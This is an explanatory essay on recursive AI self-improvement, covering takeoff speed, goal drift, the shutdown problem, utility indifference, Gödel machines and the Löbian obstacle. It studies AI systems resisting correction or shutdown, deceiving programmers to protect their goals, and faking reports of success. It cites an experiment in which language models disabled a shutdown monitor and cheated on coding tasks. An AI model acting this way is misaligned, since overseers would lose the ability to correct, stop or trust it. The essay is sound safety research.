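# Safe recursive self-improvement in AI: whether one advance could deliver it, and how it would affect takeoff speed

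## What is recursive self-improvement, and when would it count as safe?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system improves itself or builds a better successor, which then does the same. The successor may be a modified copy of the old system or a newly trained model. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" in a purely structural sense, meaning only that the process feeds back on itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can involve a whole research organisation, including AI agents, people, automated tests and computer clusters, rather than just a single program editing its own code. The process is recursive because the gains from one round add to the ability to make gains in the next.

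Every self-improvement loop has an update mechanism, the procedure that proposes, tests and accepts changes to the system. At an AI company today, it consists of researchers, code and test results. A self-improving system might also revise the update mechanism, so that later changes go through a different test from earlier ones.

### From Good's machine to the seed AI

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). He opened by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion"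 would leave human intelligence far behind. Vernor Vinge quotes most of this argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good thought it more likely than not that the first ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century.

The date was wrong, but that is little evidence against the argument. A bigger problem is that the argument doesn't specify how much better each generation of machines would be. If each generation adds only half as much improvement as the one before, even an endless series of redesigns adds up to just twice the first gain (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2), so there is no explosion. Good's premises give a reason to expect a loop, but they don't establish whether the gains hold up from one round to the next, which is what most later disagreement about speed is about.

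Good also wrote that the machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often leave out this condition when they retell the argument.

The theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky turned Good's idea into a kind of design. His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) used the name "seed AI" for a system built to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), in a short history of the idea, identifies the important part as a seed AI's ability to raise its capacity to improve as well as its performance on tasks. By contrast, an optimising compiler, which turns source code into efficient machine code, can speed up thousands of programs without becoming a better compiler. Running it on its own source code would make it faster, but the faster version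 would find the same optimisations.

Yudkowsky also distinguished two kinds of self-improving process. In a "weakly" self-improving process, a roughly constant improver works on a growing stock of material. Human culture is an example, because knowing things makes it easier to learn more and knowledge has grown at an accelerating rate, but the brains doing the learning have stayed much the same. In a "strongly" self-improving process, additions to the stock also make the improver more intelligent. Yudkowsky expected that early on, human programmers would do nearly all the improving, and a gain in the AI's ability might set off a second round of gains but not a third. He also thought a seed AI would need considerable general intelligence before it could improve itself much.

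### Three things that go by the name

People now use "self-improvement" for very different activities. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds the term applied to models that revise an answer before giving it, models that train on their own output, agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that carry out AI research. Revising an answer does not change the model, so the improvement does not carry over to the next question.

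For the larger question, it is more useful to ask who does the work of producing the next system. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, describes an October 2026 meeting where a working group had to list the conditions under which going ahead with RSI would make sense. The group soon realised they had to be clearer about what they meant by RSI. Conitzer distinguishes three arrangements.

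In the loosest sense, recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI that helps human researchers. People still do some of the steps, but AI does others, which speeds up the whole process. This already happens. John Thickstun of Cornell University told the Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Richard Socher, who runs Recursive, a start-up that pursues RSI directly, is reluctant to call such work RSI. In Xataka's *Richard Socher, CEO de Recursive y experto automejora recursiva*, he describes coding with AI, or using it to train a smaller model, as a very weak form of RSI that is really just autonomous research.

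AI could also do all the work under human approval. People would supply the hardware and sign off on each proposed step, so they would formally control everything. Conitzer doubts that this control would stay meaningful. A judge deciding on bail may see an opaque program label the defendant "high-risk", and Conitzer asks whether the judge will ever go against it. If people defer to a simple tool in a familiar setting, they will find it harder still to resist a superhuman system arguing that its even more capable successor is safe. The analogy is imperfect because the judge can't test the risk score on the spot, while reviewers of a new model can run tests on it. But someone has to decide which tests matter and what the results mean, and reviewers would be most tempted to take the AI's word on those questions.

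In its strictest sense, recursive self-improvement (RSI) means that an AI system can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve the term for this case in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar distinction in a proposal for legislation. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he separates AI as an aid in development from full RSI, in which an AI builds its successor with no human participation. Socher's full RSI system would have access to everything that shapes a model, from the training data onwards, but humans would still set its objectives and rewards.

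Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, offered a simpler division in November 2026. Ball calls recursion weak when a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. Smiths, for example, used iron to make more and stronger iron, and railways carried the materials for laying more railway. Strong recursion occurs when a technology can autonomously plan and carry out the development of its successor. Ball thinks this has never happened, even with humans, who pass on knowledge to their children but don't design better brains for them.

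Ball uses the same terms as Yudkowsky, "weak" and "strong", but separates them by who runs the work rather than by whether the improver is getting more capable. If people at a laboratory choose the projects and each new model lets them finish more of them, Ball would call that weak recursion. Yet the improver here is people and models together, and it gets better with every release, which is already some way towards what Yudkowsky meant by strong. Weak recursion in Ball's sense is therefore not necessarily slow, and Ball expects that it could produce faster gains in AI ability than any so far.

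AI that works under human approval is hard to classify in Ball's scheme, because people are still directing the work if the approval is real, but the recursion is effectively strong if approval has become a formality. Ball wants humans to keep control in practice as well as on paper, which again raises Conitzer's problem of how anyone would know whether they had.

As of late 2026, AI does much of the work of AI development. Anthropic reported that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May, and by September it estimated that Claude led 26% of its model research and development under human supervision. No developer has disclosed a system that designs its successors alone.

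### A stable design can still be a dangerous one

A system that repeatedly revises itself could have a stable design without having a safe one. A *stable design* is one whose goals and abilities survive repeated revision, whatever those goals are. A *safe design* is a stable design whose goals are acceptable to people and which people can inspect, correct and stop. The two are easy to confuse because a system that "keeps its values" sounds reassuring.

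Suppose an AI system manages a group of chemical plants. Its makers tell it to raise output but forget to mention the river that the plants drain into. Before accepting any change to itself, the system checks that the new version would rank all possible outcomes exactly as the current version does. After a thousand revisions, it is far better at chemistry, planning and negotiation. It has preserved its goal perfectly, but the river has become more polluted with each version.

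When the makers notice the omission and try to add the river to the goal, the update mechanism rejects the correction because the corrected version ranks outcomes differently from the current one. The mechanism is working as designed, but the same check that keeps a good goal from drifting also stops the makers from fixing a bad one.

This is why the definition of a safe design mentions correction and stopping as well as goals. A system disposed to accept correction or shutdown by its authorised overseers is usually called corrigible. A safe design has to be corrigible and remain so through every revision. Good's condition of docility was an early and rather limited version of this requirement. It relied on the machine to explain how to control it, which helps only if people can independently check the explanation.

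Safe self-improvement still requires stability, because a system might start with acceptable goals and a willingness to stop, then lose both over successive revisions. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors. If each revision had a 1% chance of spoiling something important, independently of the others, the chance of getting through 100 revisions intact would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. Real revisions wouldn't be independent, and overseers might catch some failures, so the figure only illustrates why surviving one revision is weak evidence about surviving a hundred.

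"Acceptable to people" leaves open the much-disputed question of which people, and a design could satisfy its owner while harming everyone else. Even the part of the definition that concerns control is more than developers say they can deliver. In a September 2026 statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times article, OpenAI admitted that it had not yet found a safe route to full RSI in which the systems stay aligned with human intentions.

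### Fast progress, sudden jumps and explosions

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, though some writers use the phrase differently. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that maps the arguments about risk from advanced AI, uses it to mean how fast the world economy grows once human-level AI has matured. It also distinguishes speed from two other ideas that are often confused with it.

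A discontinuity is a single advance that puts a measure of progress far above its earlier trend. Its size is the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. For example, if an index of AI ability has been doubling every year and a new system scores 32 times as high as the last, that is five doublings, so the discontinuity is about five years.

An intelligence explosion is rapidly accelerating progress caused by AI improving AI. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* sets a demanding standard, requiring the rate of progress to become nearly vertical over a large range of ability. Better software could bring this about only if further improvements don't become steeply harder to find, there is no ceiling just above the human level, and progress depends mainly on intelligence rather than on physical processes that can't be sped up. These conditions supply much of what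 Good left out. A second route is through hardware, with AI systems designing better chips, which run more AI systems, which then design even better chips.

Either can happen without the other. Take an index of ability that starts out doubling every 12 months:

| | No explosion | Explosion |
|---|---|---|
| **No discontinuity** | It goes on doubling every 12 months | Doublings take 12 months, then 6, then 3, and so on |
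| **Discontinuity** | One system arrives five years ahead of the trend, then doublings take 12 months again | One system arrives five years ahead of the trend, then the doublings get shorter and shorter |

An explosion without a discontinuity is probably the hardest of these to picture. If the doubling times of 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months kept halving forever, they would add up to 24 months. On paper, ability would become infinite within two years, though in practice it would reach some physical limit. But no single step has to be large. If developers released a new system each time ability rose by a tenth, each release would improve on the last by the same proportion, and the releases would come closer and closer together. Someone who tested AI only once a year would see ability double in the first year and rise enormously in the second, and might well mistake that rise for a discontinuity.

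The opposite case, a sudden jump in ability without faster progress afterwards, could come from a technology that is useless until it is complete. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives the example of whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a working brain. An emulation that is 99% complete presumably has far less than 99% of the ability, so the last piece could bring a large gain all at once. If the emulated mind then found further improvements as hard to make as human researchers do, progress would return to an ordinary pace from a higher level.

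Growth in the top left corner of the table needn't be slow either. It can shift to a faster but steady rate, doubling every few weeks, and never explode. Yudkowsky expects both a jump and an explosion, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects an explosion without the jump, and the economist Robin Hanson expects neither. An explosion may also begin well after AI reaches human level, if slower growth comes first.

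That leaves three questions about safe RSI. What would a design need in order to revise itself repeatedly while keeping its goals and staying under human control? Could one discovery provide all of this, or would it take many advances? And how would such a design affect how quickly AI surpassed human ability?

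## What must a design preserve as it rewrites itself?

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides one round of self-improvement into four steps. The update mechanism finds a weakness in the system, proposes a change, tests the changed version, and installs or discards it. For example, a coding agent might keep submitting patches without running them. Its update mechanism detects this, drafts an instruction to run the tests first, and tries the instruction on coding tasks the agent hasn't seen. If the results improve, the mechanism keeps the instruction, and the successor is the same agent with that standing instruction added.

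The mechanism can change itself through the same steps. Suppose it has been using counts of past failures to adjust how the agent picks its training examples. It might propose comparing several ways of picking them instead, test that idea in a few trial rounds of improvement, and adopt it. The new procedure then produces every later change of this kind.

Sₜ is the system after t rounds, and Uₜ is its update mechanism at that point. Uₜ produces both the next system, Sₜ₊₁, and the next mechanism, Uₜ₊₁. Uₜ includes both the part that proposes changes and the part that judges them. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) treats these parts separately, as an updater and an evaluator.

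Suppose engineers have established that Uₜ never accepts a system that ignores a shutdown command. Sₜ₊₁ will then not ignore one. But Uₜ₊₁ chooses Sₜ₊₂, and if Uₜ₊₁ differs from Uₜ, their result doesn't cover it. For example, the mechanism might speed itself up by dropping the slowest tenth of its tests, including the only ones in which someone orders a shutdown in the middle of a long task. The trimmed version passes because it gives the same verdict as the old one on every past candidate. No past candidate failed the shutdown tests, but a future one could, and Uₜ₊₁ could accept it because it no longer runs them.

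A lasting guarantee would therefore have to cover the mechanism's choice of its own replacement. Uₜ must accept only systems that obey shutdown, and only mechanisms that meet this whole condition. The condition refers to itself, and whether a system could prove that a smarter successor meets it is a hard problem in logic. Without a proof, someone has to check again whenever U changes, because the change may invalidate earlier checks, as Pu and colleagues warn. Engineers could instead freeze the part of U that tests for safety. One guarantee would then cover every round, provided the old tests still work on a far more capable system.

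### What has to carry over

Most obviously, a design must preserve its abilities. A revision that makes a system better at one task can make it worse at another, and small losses are hard to detect. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, gives an example from chess programming, where confirming that a new version is 1% better takes more than 10,000 games against the old one. Even 10,000 is on the low side. A score of 5,050 to 4,950 is only one standard deviation from an even split, so (leaving draws aside) a new version that was no better would do at least that well about one time in six. Turchin also expects testing to get harder, since the number of possible internal states grows exponentially with the number of variables in a program. If the self-improvement mechanism does too little testing, bugs accumulate from version to version until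 the system is unreliable.

The system's goals also have to carry over. Gong and colleagues use "intent drift" to mean a gradual shift in a system's priorities, as when a research agent comes to favour publishable findings over replicating its results. This can happen even if each revision changes the goal only slightly.

Successors also have to inherit corrigibility. Shutting down a system achieves little if it has already built a more capable one that won't shut down on request. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) separates the narrow problem of getting an agent to obey shutdown requests, and not to block them, from corrigibility, which also includes being honest with overseers and repairing and preserving safety measures. Solving the narrow problem might be enough for a system that never changes, but a system that rebuilds itself needs the wider property because it may rebuild its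 own off switch.

The test used to decide which changes to accept must also stay valid. If the mechanism can edit the test, scores may rise just because the test has become easier. But a fixed test that is biased will keep favouring whatever it wrongly rewards. Suitable test problems can also run out. Turchin notes that once a system outperforms people, few problems of known difficulty are left to measure it against.

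Some bad changes will get through any test, so overseers need a way to undo them. Keeping a copy of the old version isn't always enough. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which contaminated test tasks led a self-modifying system to instruct its coding agent to skip a standard security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and kept writing insecure code, even after further rounds on clean tasks. To undo such a change, overseers have to trace everything derived from it, and they can't reverse what the system has already done in the outside world.

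A merely stable design could undo its own bad revisions. A safe one has to leave that power with people.

### How small errors add up

If each revision independently keeps the goal intact with probability p, the goal survives n revisions with probability p^n. Cutting the 1% failure rate in the earlier example to 0.1% raises the chance of surviving 100 revisions from 37% to about 90%.

| Chance that one revision keeps the goal | After 10 revisions | After 100 | After 1,000 |
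|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A system that revises itself ten times as many times needs a failure rate per revision ten times lower to have the same chance of keeping its goal. With a million revisions, it would need a rate of about one in ten million to have a 90% chance. Nobody could confirm a rate that low by trying out revisions and counting the failures, which is much of the appeal of mathematical proof.

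These figures assume that failures are independent, and often they won't be. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the test has a blind spot so bad that every revision damages the goal, and that otherwise the test is perfect. Then a single revision has a 99% chance of doing no harm, and so does a series of 100, because either every revision does damage or none does. The risk might also shrink as the system gets better at checking its own work. If the first revision had a 1% chance of failure and each later one had a tenth of the chance before it, the total risk would stay below 1.2% however long the series went on.

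Damage can also come from steady selection against aligned behaviour. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a population of AI systems in which aligned behaviour makes a system slightly worse at reproducing. With a 5% reproductive disadvantage per generation and no offsetting benefit, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems falls to about 8% of its starting value within 50 generations (0.95^50 ≈ 0.077). More accurate copying wouldn't prevent this decline, because it results from the aligned systems' lower reproduction rather than from copying errors.

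Correction can make a bigger difference than a modest gain in reliability. If overseers reverse nine out of ten bad revisions before the next revision, a 1% failure rate effectively becomes 0.1%, and the chance of surviving 100 revisions rises back to 90%. Late repairs also help. Suppose each revision has a 1% chance of spoiling a good version, and overseers have a 20% chance per round of repairing a spoiled one. In the long run, the system will be in good order about 95% of the time (0.20/0.21), no matter how many revisions it goes through. Overseers would need some measure of drift to do this, such as the index in *SAHOO* (2026), which combines changes in the meaning, distribution, structure and wording of a system's outputs.

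But repair only works if the damaged system still allows it. If a revision makes the system unwilling to accept correction, or makes it hide what it is doing from its overseers, the chance of repair may drop to zero and the table applies again. A loss of corrigibility is therefore worse than a similar-sized loss of ability, which people could still fix.

### Which agents would keep their goals?

A capable system might also change its goal on purpose. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when an ideal agent would do so. At each step, the agent chooses an action, and also chooses either the policy (the rule for picking actions) or the utility function (the score it gives to outcomes) that it will have at the next step. It maximises its total expected future utility, giving somewhat less weight to later utility.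 Whether it keeps its goal depends on how it calculates that total.

One of their examples is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets utility from winning. It discovers a bug that would let it replace its utility function with one that gives every situation the top score.

A "hedonistic" agent swaps its utility function for one that every outcome satisfies. It scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment, so the swap gives it the highest possible total. Afterwards it has no reason to play chess. At worst, its only remaining goal is to survive so that it keeps getting high scores, which could make it hard to stop.

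An "ignorant" agent scores the future with its present utility function, but it predicts that future as though its present policy will keep choosing its actions. It therefore expects the same utility whether or not it modifies itself. This makes it indifferent to changing its goal, and it could wreck its own program by accident. Designers might easily build such an agent unintentionally, since standard models place the agent outside the world it acts on.

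A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, but it correctly predicts that its future self will act on whatever policy or goal it has by then. A version that was content with any position would lose chess games, which scores badly by the agent's present standards, so the agent doesn't exploit the bug. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent of this kind, if it starts out choosing optimally, makes only changes that are harmless by its original goal. An optimal policy won't switch to one that would act worse in some situation that could arise, because that would lower the expected total utility. The next policy is therefore optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to each one after it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already reached a similar result for agents that modify themselves only when they strictly gain by it, a restriction the later proof doesn't need.

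Despite the theorem, a realistic agent might tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened, since that would change the agent's inputs but not its goal. The theorem also assumes that the agent always finds the best action and knows what every change to itself would do. A real system designing a successor more capable than itself is unlikely to meet either condition.

### What happens when the reasoning is slightly off?

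*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) extended the analysis to agents that have a slightly wrong utility function, hold slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or discount the future too steeply. Self-modification doesn't make any of these errors worse. An agent that chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong goal will keep pursuing that goal, and the loss stays within a fixed limit.

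If the agent's choices fall slightly short of the best ones, the harm can grow exponentially over time. Suppose its choices come within ε of the best possible total value, and it discounts value by a factor γ, just below 1, for each step into the future. A loss of δ that lies t−1 steps ahead counts today as only γ^(t−1) × δ. The agent may overlook a loss that counts for no more than ε today, so the real loss at step t can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). This loss is limited only by 1/(1−γ), the most the agent could have gained.

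With γ at 0.99, that ceiling is 100. If ε is 0.1, a thousandth of the ceiling, the possible loss is still below 0.3 after 100 steps but reaches about 15 after 500 and the full 100 after about 690. The agent accepts a flawed change because the harm is so far off that it hardly counts, and by the time the harm arrives, the agent is following a different policy.

This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would do so badly. They also assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and that nobody can correct it. But unlike the random failures in the table, this decline doesn't require repeated bad luck. An almost perfect first choice can lead to all of it. Better reasoning delays the decline, but ruling it out would require perfect choices or some outside correction.

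### Why a stable goal gets in the way of correction

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent would resist outside correction. It judges any correction by its current goal, as the chemical-plant system did when it refused to take the river into account. By that standard, a correction from its makers is no better than a random corruption of its memory. An agent whose goal is supposed to change as it learns might even modify itself to stop learning.

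*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that maximises a utility function U and then learns that its programmers meant it to maximise something else. This gives the agent no reason to switch, and may even give it a reason to deceive them so that they leave U alone. Penalties for deception or for disabling an off switch don't remove the motive, and the agent can look for methods that the penalties don't cover. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no incentive to resist being corrected, and they tried to design one for the crudest form of correction, a shutdown button.

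The agent in their model acts, finds out whether anyone has pressed the shutdown button, and acts again. It has one utility function for normal work and another that rewards shutting down. If the reward for shutting down is too small, the agent will try to stop people from pressing the button, and if it is too large, the agent will try to get them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference technique makes the agent expect the same utility whether or not the button is pressed. It adds to the shutdown utility the difference between what the agent would have expected from carrying on and what it expects from shutting down. The agent then obeys the button and won't give up any of its normal utility to change the odds that someone presses it.

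The agent won't give up anything to make its successors obey the shutdown button either. Suppose it is writing software to run construction machinery. Version A halts the machines on a shutdown command and is worth 99 in normal operation. Version B ignores the command and is worth 100. The shutdown utility function gives A a score of 0 and B a score of minus one million. But if the button is pressed, the agent also receives a correction that raises the score to the version's value in normal operation. For B the correction is 1,000,100. B is therefore worth 100 whether or not anyone presses the button, and A is worth 99, so the agent picks B. Soares and colleagues proved that it would do so however small B's advantage in normal operation and however bad its shutdown score.

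Utility indifference also gives the agent a reason to shut itself down. Because the agent plans as if the shutdown button will never be pressed, it would build a device to press the button whenever it lost a coin toss, so that its calculation included only futures in which it won.

Designers also can't simply tell the agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour no matter what, since it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Soares and colleagues didn't find a solution. They wanted an agent that ensures its successors obey shutdown and otherwise does its job, but making successors controllable can require giving something up, and it was unclear how much the agent should give up.

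### Can corrigibility pass to a successor?

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) suggests avoiding resistance by building agents that behave as if they will never be shut down or modified. Such an agent has no incentive to fight correction, but it also has little incentive to keep its shutdown button working. If it ignores its own self-modifications too, it risks damaging itself by accident, as the ignorant agent does.

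*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) tries to use goal preservation to maintain an agent's shutdown behaviour. It puts that behaviour into the reward function and argues that the agent, in protecting the function, will pass the behaviour on to its successors. The argument assumes that people build the agent in a certain way and that its surroundings don't work against it. The agent would presumably protect any mistakes in its reward function too, though people could still shut it down.

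*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) deals with goal updates as well as shutdown. The method first gives the agent a way to refuse any update without losing anything, so it has no reason to block updates by other means. It then replaces the agent's goal with one that scores each action by how well it would serve the old goal if the agent refused updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The best action is therefore the same as before, except that the agent now accepts updates. The agent also considers only the score for its current choice, so it gains nothing by protecting itself to earn later scores.

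Hudson tried a version of this on three language models by describing the new goal in a prompt. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. The rate at which they disabled the monitor fell from 73% to 1%. They still cheated about nine times in ten, so a corrigible system can behave badly until someone corrects it.

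To cover successors, Hudson adds a penalty, larger than any possible gain, for creating an agent that isn't corrigible or wouldn't pass corrigibility on. In a simplified model, the resulting agent accepts updates and has no incentive to build successors that don't. But the proof assumes that someone already knows which actions create uncorrectable agents, and finding that out is most of the problem when a system is designing an unfamiliar successor. The guarantee of no lost performance also holds only when performance is measured by a goal that already includes the penalty. An agent that passes up a more productive successor because nobody could correct it does worse by its original goal. Soares and colleagues found much the same trade-off.

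Even so, goal preservation and corrigibility needn't conflict if changes that arise inside the update mechanism must leave the goal alone, while authorised people can alter it through a designated channel. Whoever controls that channel then controls the goal, and Hudson warns that they could turn a broadly beneficial AI to private ends. The rules about who may use the channel would therefore also have to survive every revision.

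## Can a system prove that a smarter successor is safe?

A mathematical proof would be the strongest check an update mechanism could run on a proposed change, because it covers every case that fits its assumptions, not just the cases somebody tested. If each revision came with a sound proof that it did no harm, there would be no small risks to build up over a thousand revisions.

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program, called a Gödel machine, that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worth making.

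### How the Gödel machine works

The machine starts out running a problem solver, possibly a poor one, that deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. The proof searcher tries out programs that generate proofs, giving the shortest programs the most running time. These programs can also write candidate replacements for the machine's own code.

Every proof starts from axioms that the designers supply. These axioms describe how the hardware gets from one step to the next, what the original software is, how the environment may respond to the machine's actions, and what the machine should maximise, usually its expected total reward over its remaining lifetime. The machine can hold a full description of its own program without circularity, since a program can print its own text.

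The searcher looks for a theorem of one particular form:

*expected utility of switching to the new code now > expected utility of keeping the current code and searching on*

When it finds one, the machine runs the new code, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber argues that any rewrite the machine makes in this way is globally optimal, because the option of continuing to search already includes every better rewrite the machine might find later. If one of those were worth waiting for, the inequality would be false, and the machine shouldn't be able to prove it. His argument requires the axioms to be consistent. Strictly, they also have to be true, because consistent axioms can still have false consequences.

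So the designers need correct axioms about the world. They can assume very little, for instance only that the environment follows some computable probability distribution, but then the machine can prove very little. If they assume something false, it may prove that a harmful rewrite is beneficial. The machine also judges benefit only by the utility function they wrote, so it could correctly prove that a rewrite raises output at the chemical plants even if the rewrite would also pollute the river and harm people living nearby.

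The machine may also never find a useful proof. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine has to ignore an improvement if the statement that it would help is one of them. It also can't use a proof that is too long to find with the time and memory it has. People routinely adopt improvements based on evidence, and the progress of neural networks has consisted largely of changes that nobody proved would help. Schmidhuber's reply that people can't do much either if no proof exists therefore seems wrong as a description of engineering.

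A deeper difficulty is that the machine seems to need a proof that its own proofs are reliable, even to justify a modest change. One of Schmidhuber's own examples is doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. He suggests that the value of this change may be easy to prove, since making it takes almost no time compared with the machine's lifetime. But a faster searcher only makes the machine find rewrites sooner, which is good if the rewrites are good, and that depends on whether the machine's proofs are right.

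### The Löbian obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies this difficulty using a simpler kind of agent. A "tiling" agent will approve the construction of agents much like itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose a system controls the gates of a dam. It changes a gate setting only if it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the town downstream will stay dry. It is considering a successor that uses the same axioms and the same rule but finds proofs a thousand times faster. The controller would like to argue as follows:

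1. The successor will choose a setting only if T proves that the setting keeps the town dry.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So the town will stay dry.

*Tiling Agents*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum for such research, defines trust here as the ability to prove that later agents' conclusions will be true. That proof is step 2, and the controller can't produce it.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Write □φ for "T proves φ". For any statement φ:

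*If T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.*

In words, a system can prove "if I can prove this, it's true" only about statements that it can already prove. The argument is short. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. A standard construction gives a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ". T can then reason like this:

1. If T proves ψ, then T proves the equivalent statement, □ψ → φ.
2. If T proves ψ, then T can also verify that proof, so it proves □ψ. Combined with the previous line, this means that T proves φ. So □ψ → □φ.
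3. By supposition, □φ → φ. So □ψ → φ.
4. But that is just what ψ amounts to, so T has now proved ψ.
5. Having proved ψ, T can verify that too, which gives □ψ. By line 3, φ follows.

Suppose the designers add □φ → φ to T as an axiom for every φ, so that the controller trusts all its own proofs. By Löb's theorem, T then proves every φ, including 0 = 1. T therefore also proves that every gate setting keeps the town dry, even the settings that would flood it.

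Suppose the controller also has to test the flood siren at some point, but on no particular day. It reasons that its successor will either do the test or put it off only after proving that somebody will do it. Either way the siren will get tested, so the controller sees no need to test it today. Every successor reasons the same way, and the siren is never tested. Each agent relies on the next one's proof, and nothing outside the chain supports any of those proofs. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

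Designers can avoid this problem for a limited number of revisions by starting with stronger axioms. Call the original axioms T₀, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true. This is safe because the assumption covers only T₀, not T₁ itself. A controller that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀, but that successor can't approve another one that uses T₀. To allow a hundred revisions, the designers would have to start with T₁₀₀ and lose a level each time. Later versions might have faster hardware and better search methods, but they would accept fewer and fewer mathematical assumptions, and the last couldn't approve any successor. Starting at an infinite level doesn't remove the limit, because the first successor would still have to use a lower level, and any such descent ends after finitely many steps.

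### Trusting what one cannot predict

The controller could skip step 2 if it worked out exactly which gates the successor would open in every possible flood and checked each decision itself. But a controller that could do this could already run the gates as well as the successor.

Reasoning about a successor without this kind of foresight is called Vingean reflection, after Vernor Vinge, who argued that nobody can foresee in detail what a greater-than-human intelligence would do. Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that a real agent is part of the world it reasons about, so its model of the world has to fit inside that world. This also puts a physical limit on foresight, because an agent has no room for a complete working model of a successor larger than itself.

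The older agent therefore has to argue from general properties of its successor, such as what the successor is trying to do and what standard of evidence it applies before acting. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this as a test for proposed solutions. A theorem that assumes the older agent knows each of the newer one's actions in advance doesn't address the main difficulty.

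### Proposed repairs and what they cost

*Parametric polymorphism*, a repair from the 2013 work, lets every generation keep the same axioms. It adds a symbol, κ, for a whole number that the axioms don't specify. In one version, the rule of trust is that if κ is above zero, whatever the system proves about κ is true of κ − 1.

Suppose the successor acts only after proving that the town will stay dry for the next κ days. The older controller can then conclude that the town will stay dry for κ − 1 days after the handover. If it keeps the town dry itself on the first day, the total is κ days, which is what it had to prove. The successor can use the same argument about its own successor. Löb's theorem doesn't block this, because the system trusts itself only if κ is above zero, and it can't prove that κ is above zero.

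This approach limits which goals an agent can hand on. People outside the system can see that the argument works for any number of days, but the agent itself can never infer "always" from "κ days". An open-ended task, such as testing the siren eventually, has no countdown, so the controller can't leave it to a successor under this approach. That does at least prevent the endless procrastination.

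Another approach is to give up certainty. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent can be 99% confident in its own conclusions without being able to prove everything. Paul Christiano and colleagues found a consistent way for a system of probabilities to describe itself, but Demski and colleagues note that it isn't computationally feasible.

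Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is at least computable, though far too slow for practical use. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and treats each probability as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the statement is true. It requires that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits at limited risk. This is weaker than the usual standard of rationality, which requires that no bookmaker can offer you a set of bets that is certain to take your money. A reasoner with limited computing time can't meet the usual standard, because a bookmaker who had done more of the arithmetic would always win. A trader could exploit a logical inductor that consistently overrated its own later conclusions, so over time its prices come to reflect roughly how far its later beliefs deserve trust.

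Logical induction guarantees good probabilities only in the long run. The early probabilities can be almost anything, and the theory gives no date by which they become good, so an agent deciding today whether to build a successor can't rely on that guarantee. Demski and colleagues also found it hard to base decisions on logical induction. At any moment the system has probabilities for only finitely many statements, and a statement describing all its current beliefs would be far longer than any of those. It therefore has no ready way to weigh the sets of beliefs it might later hold.

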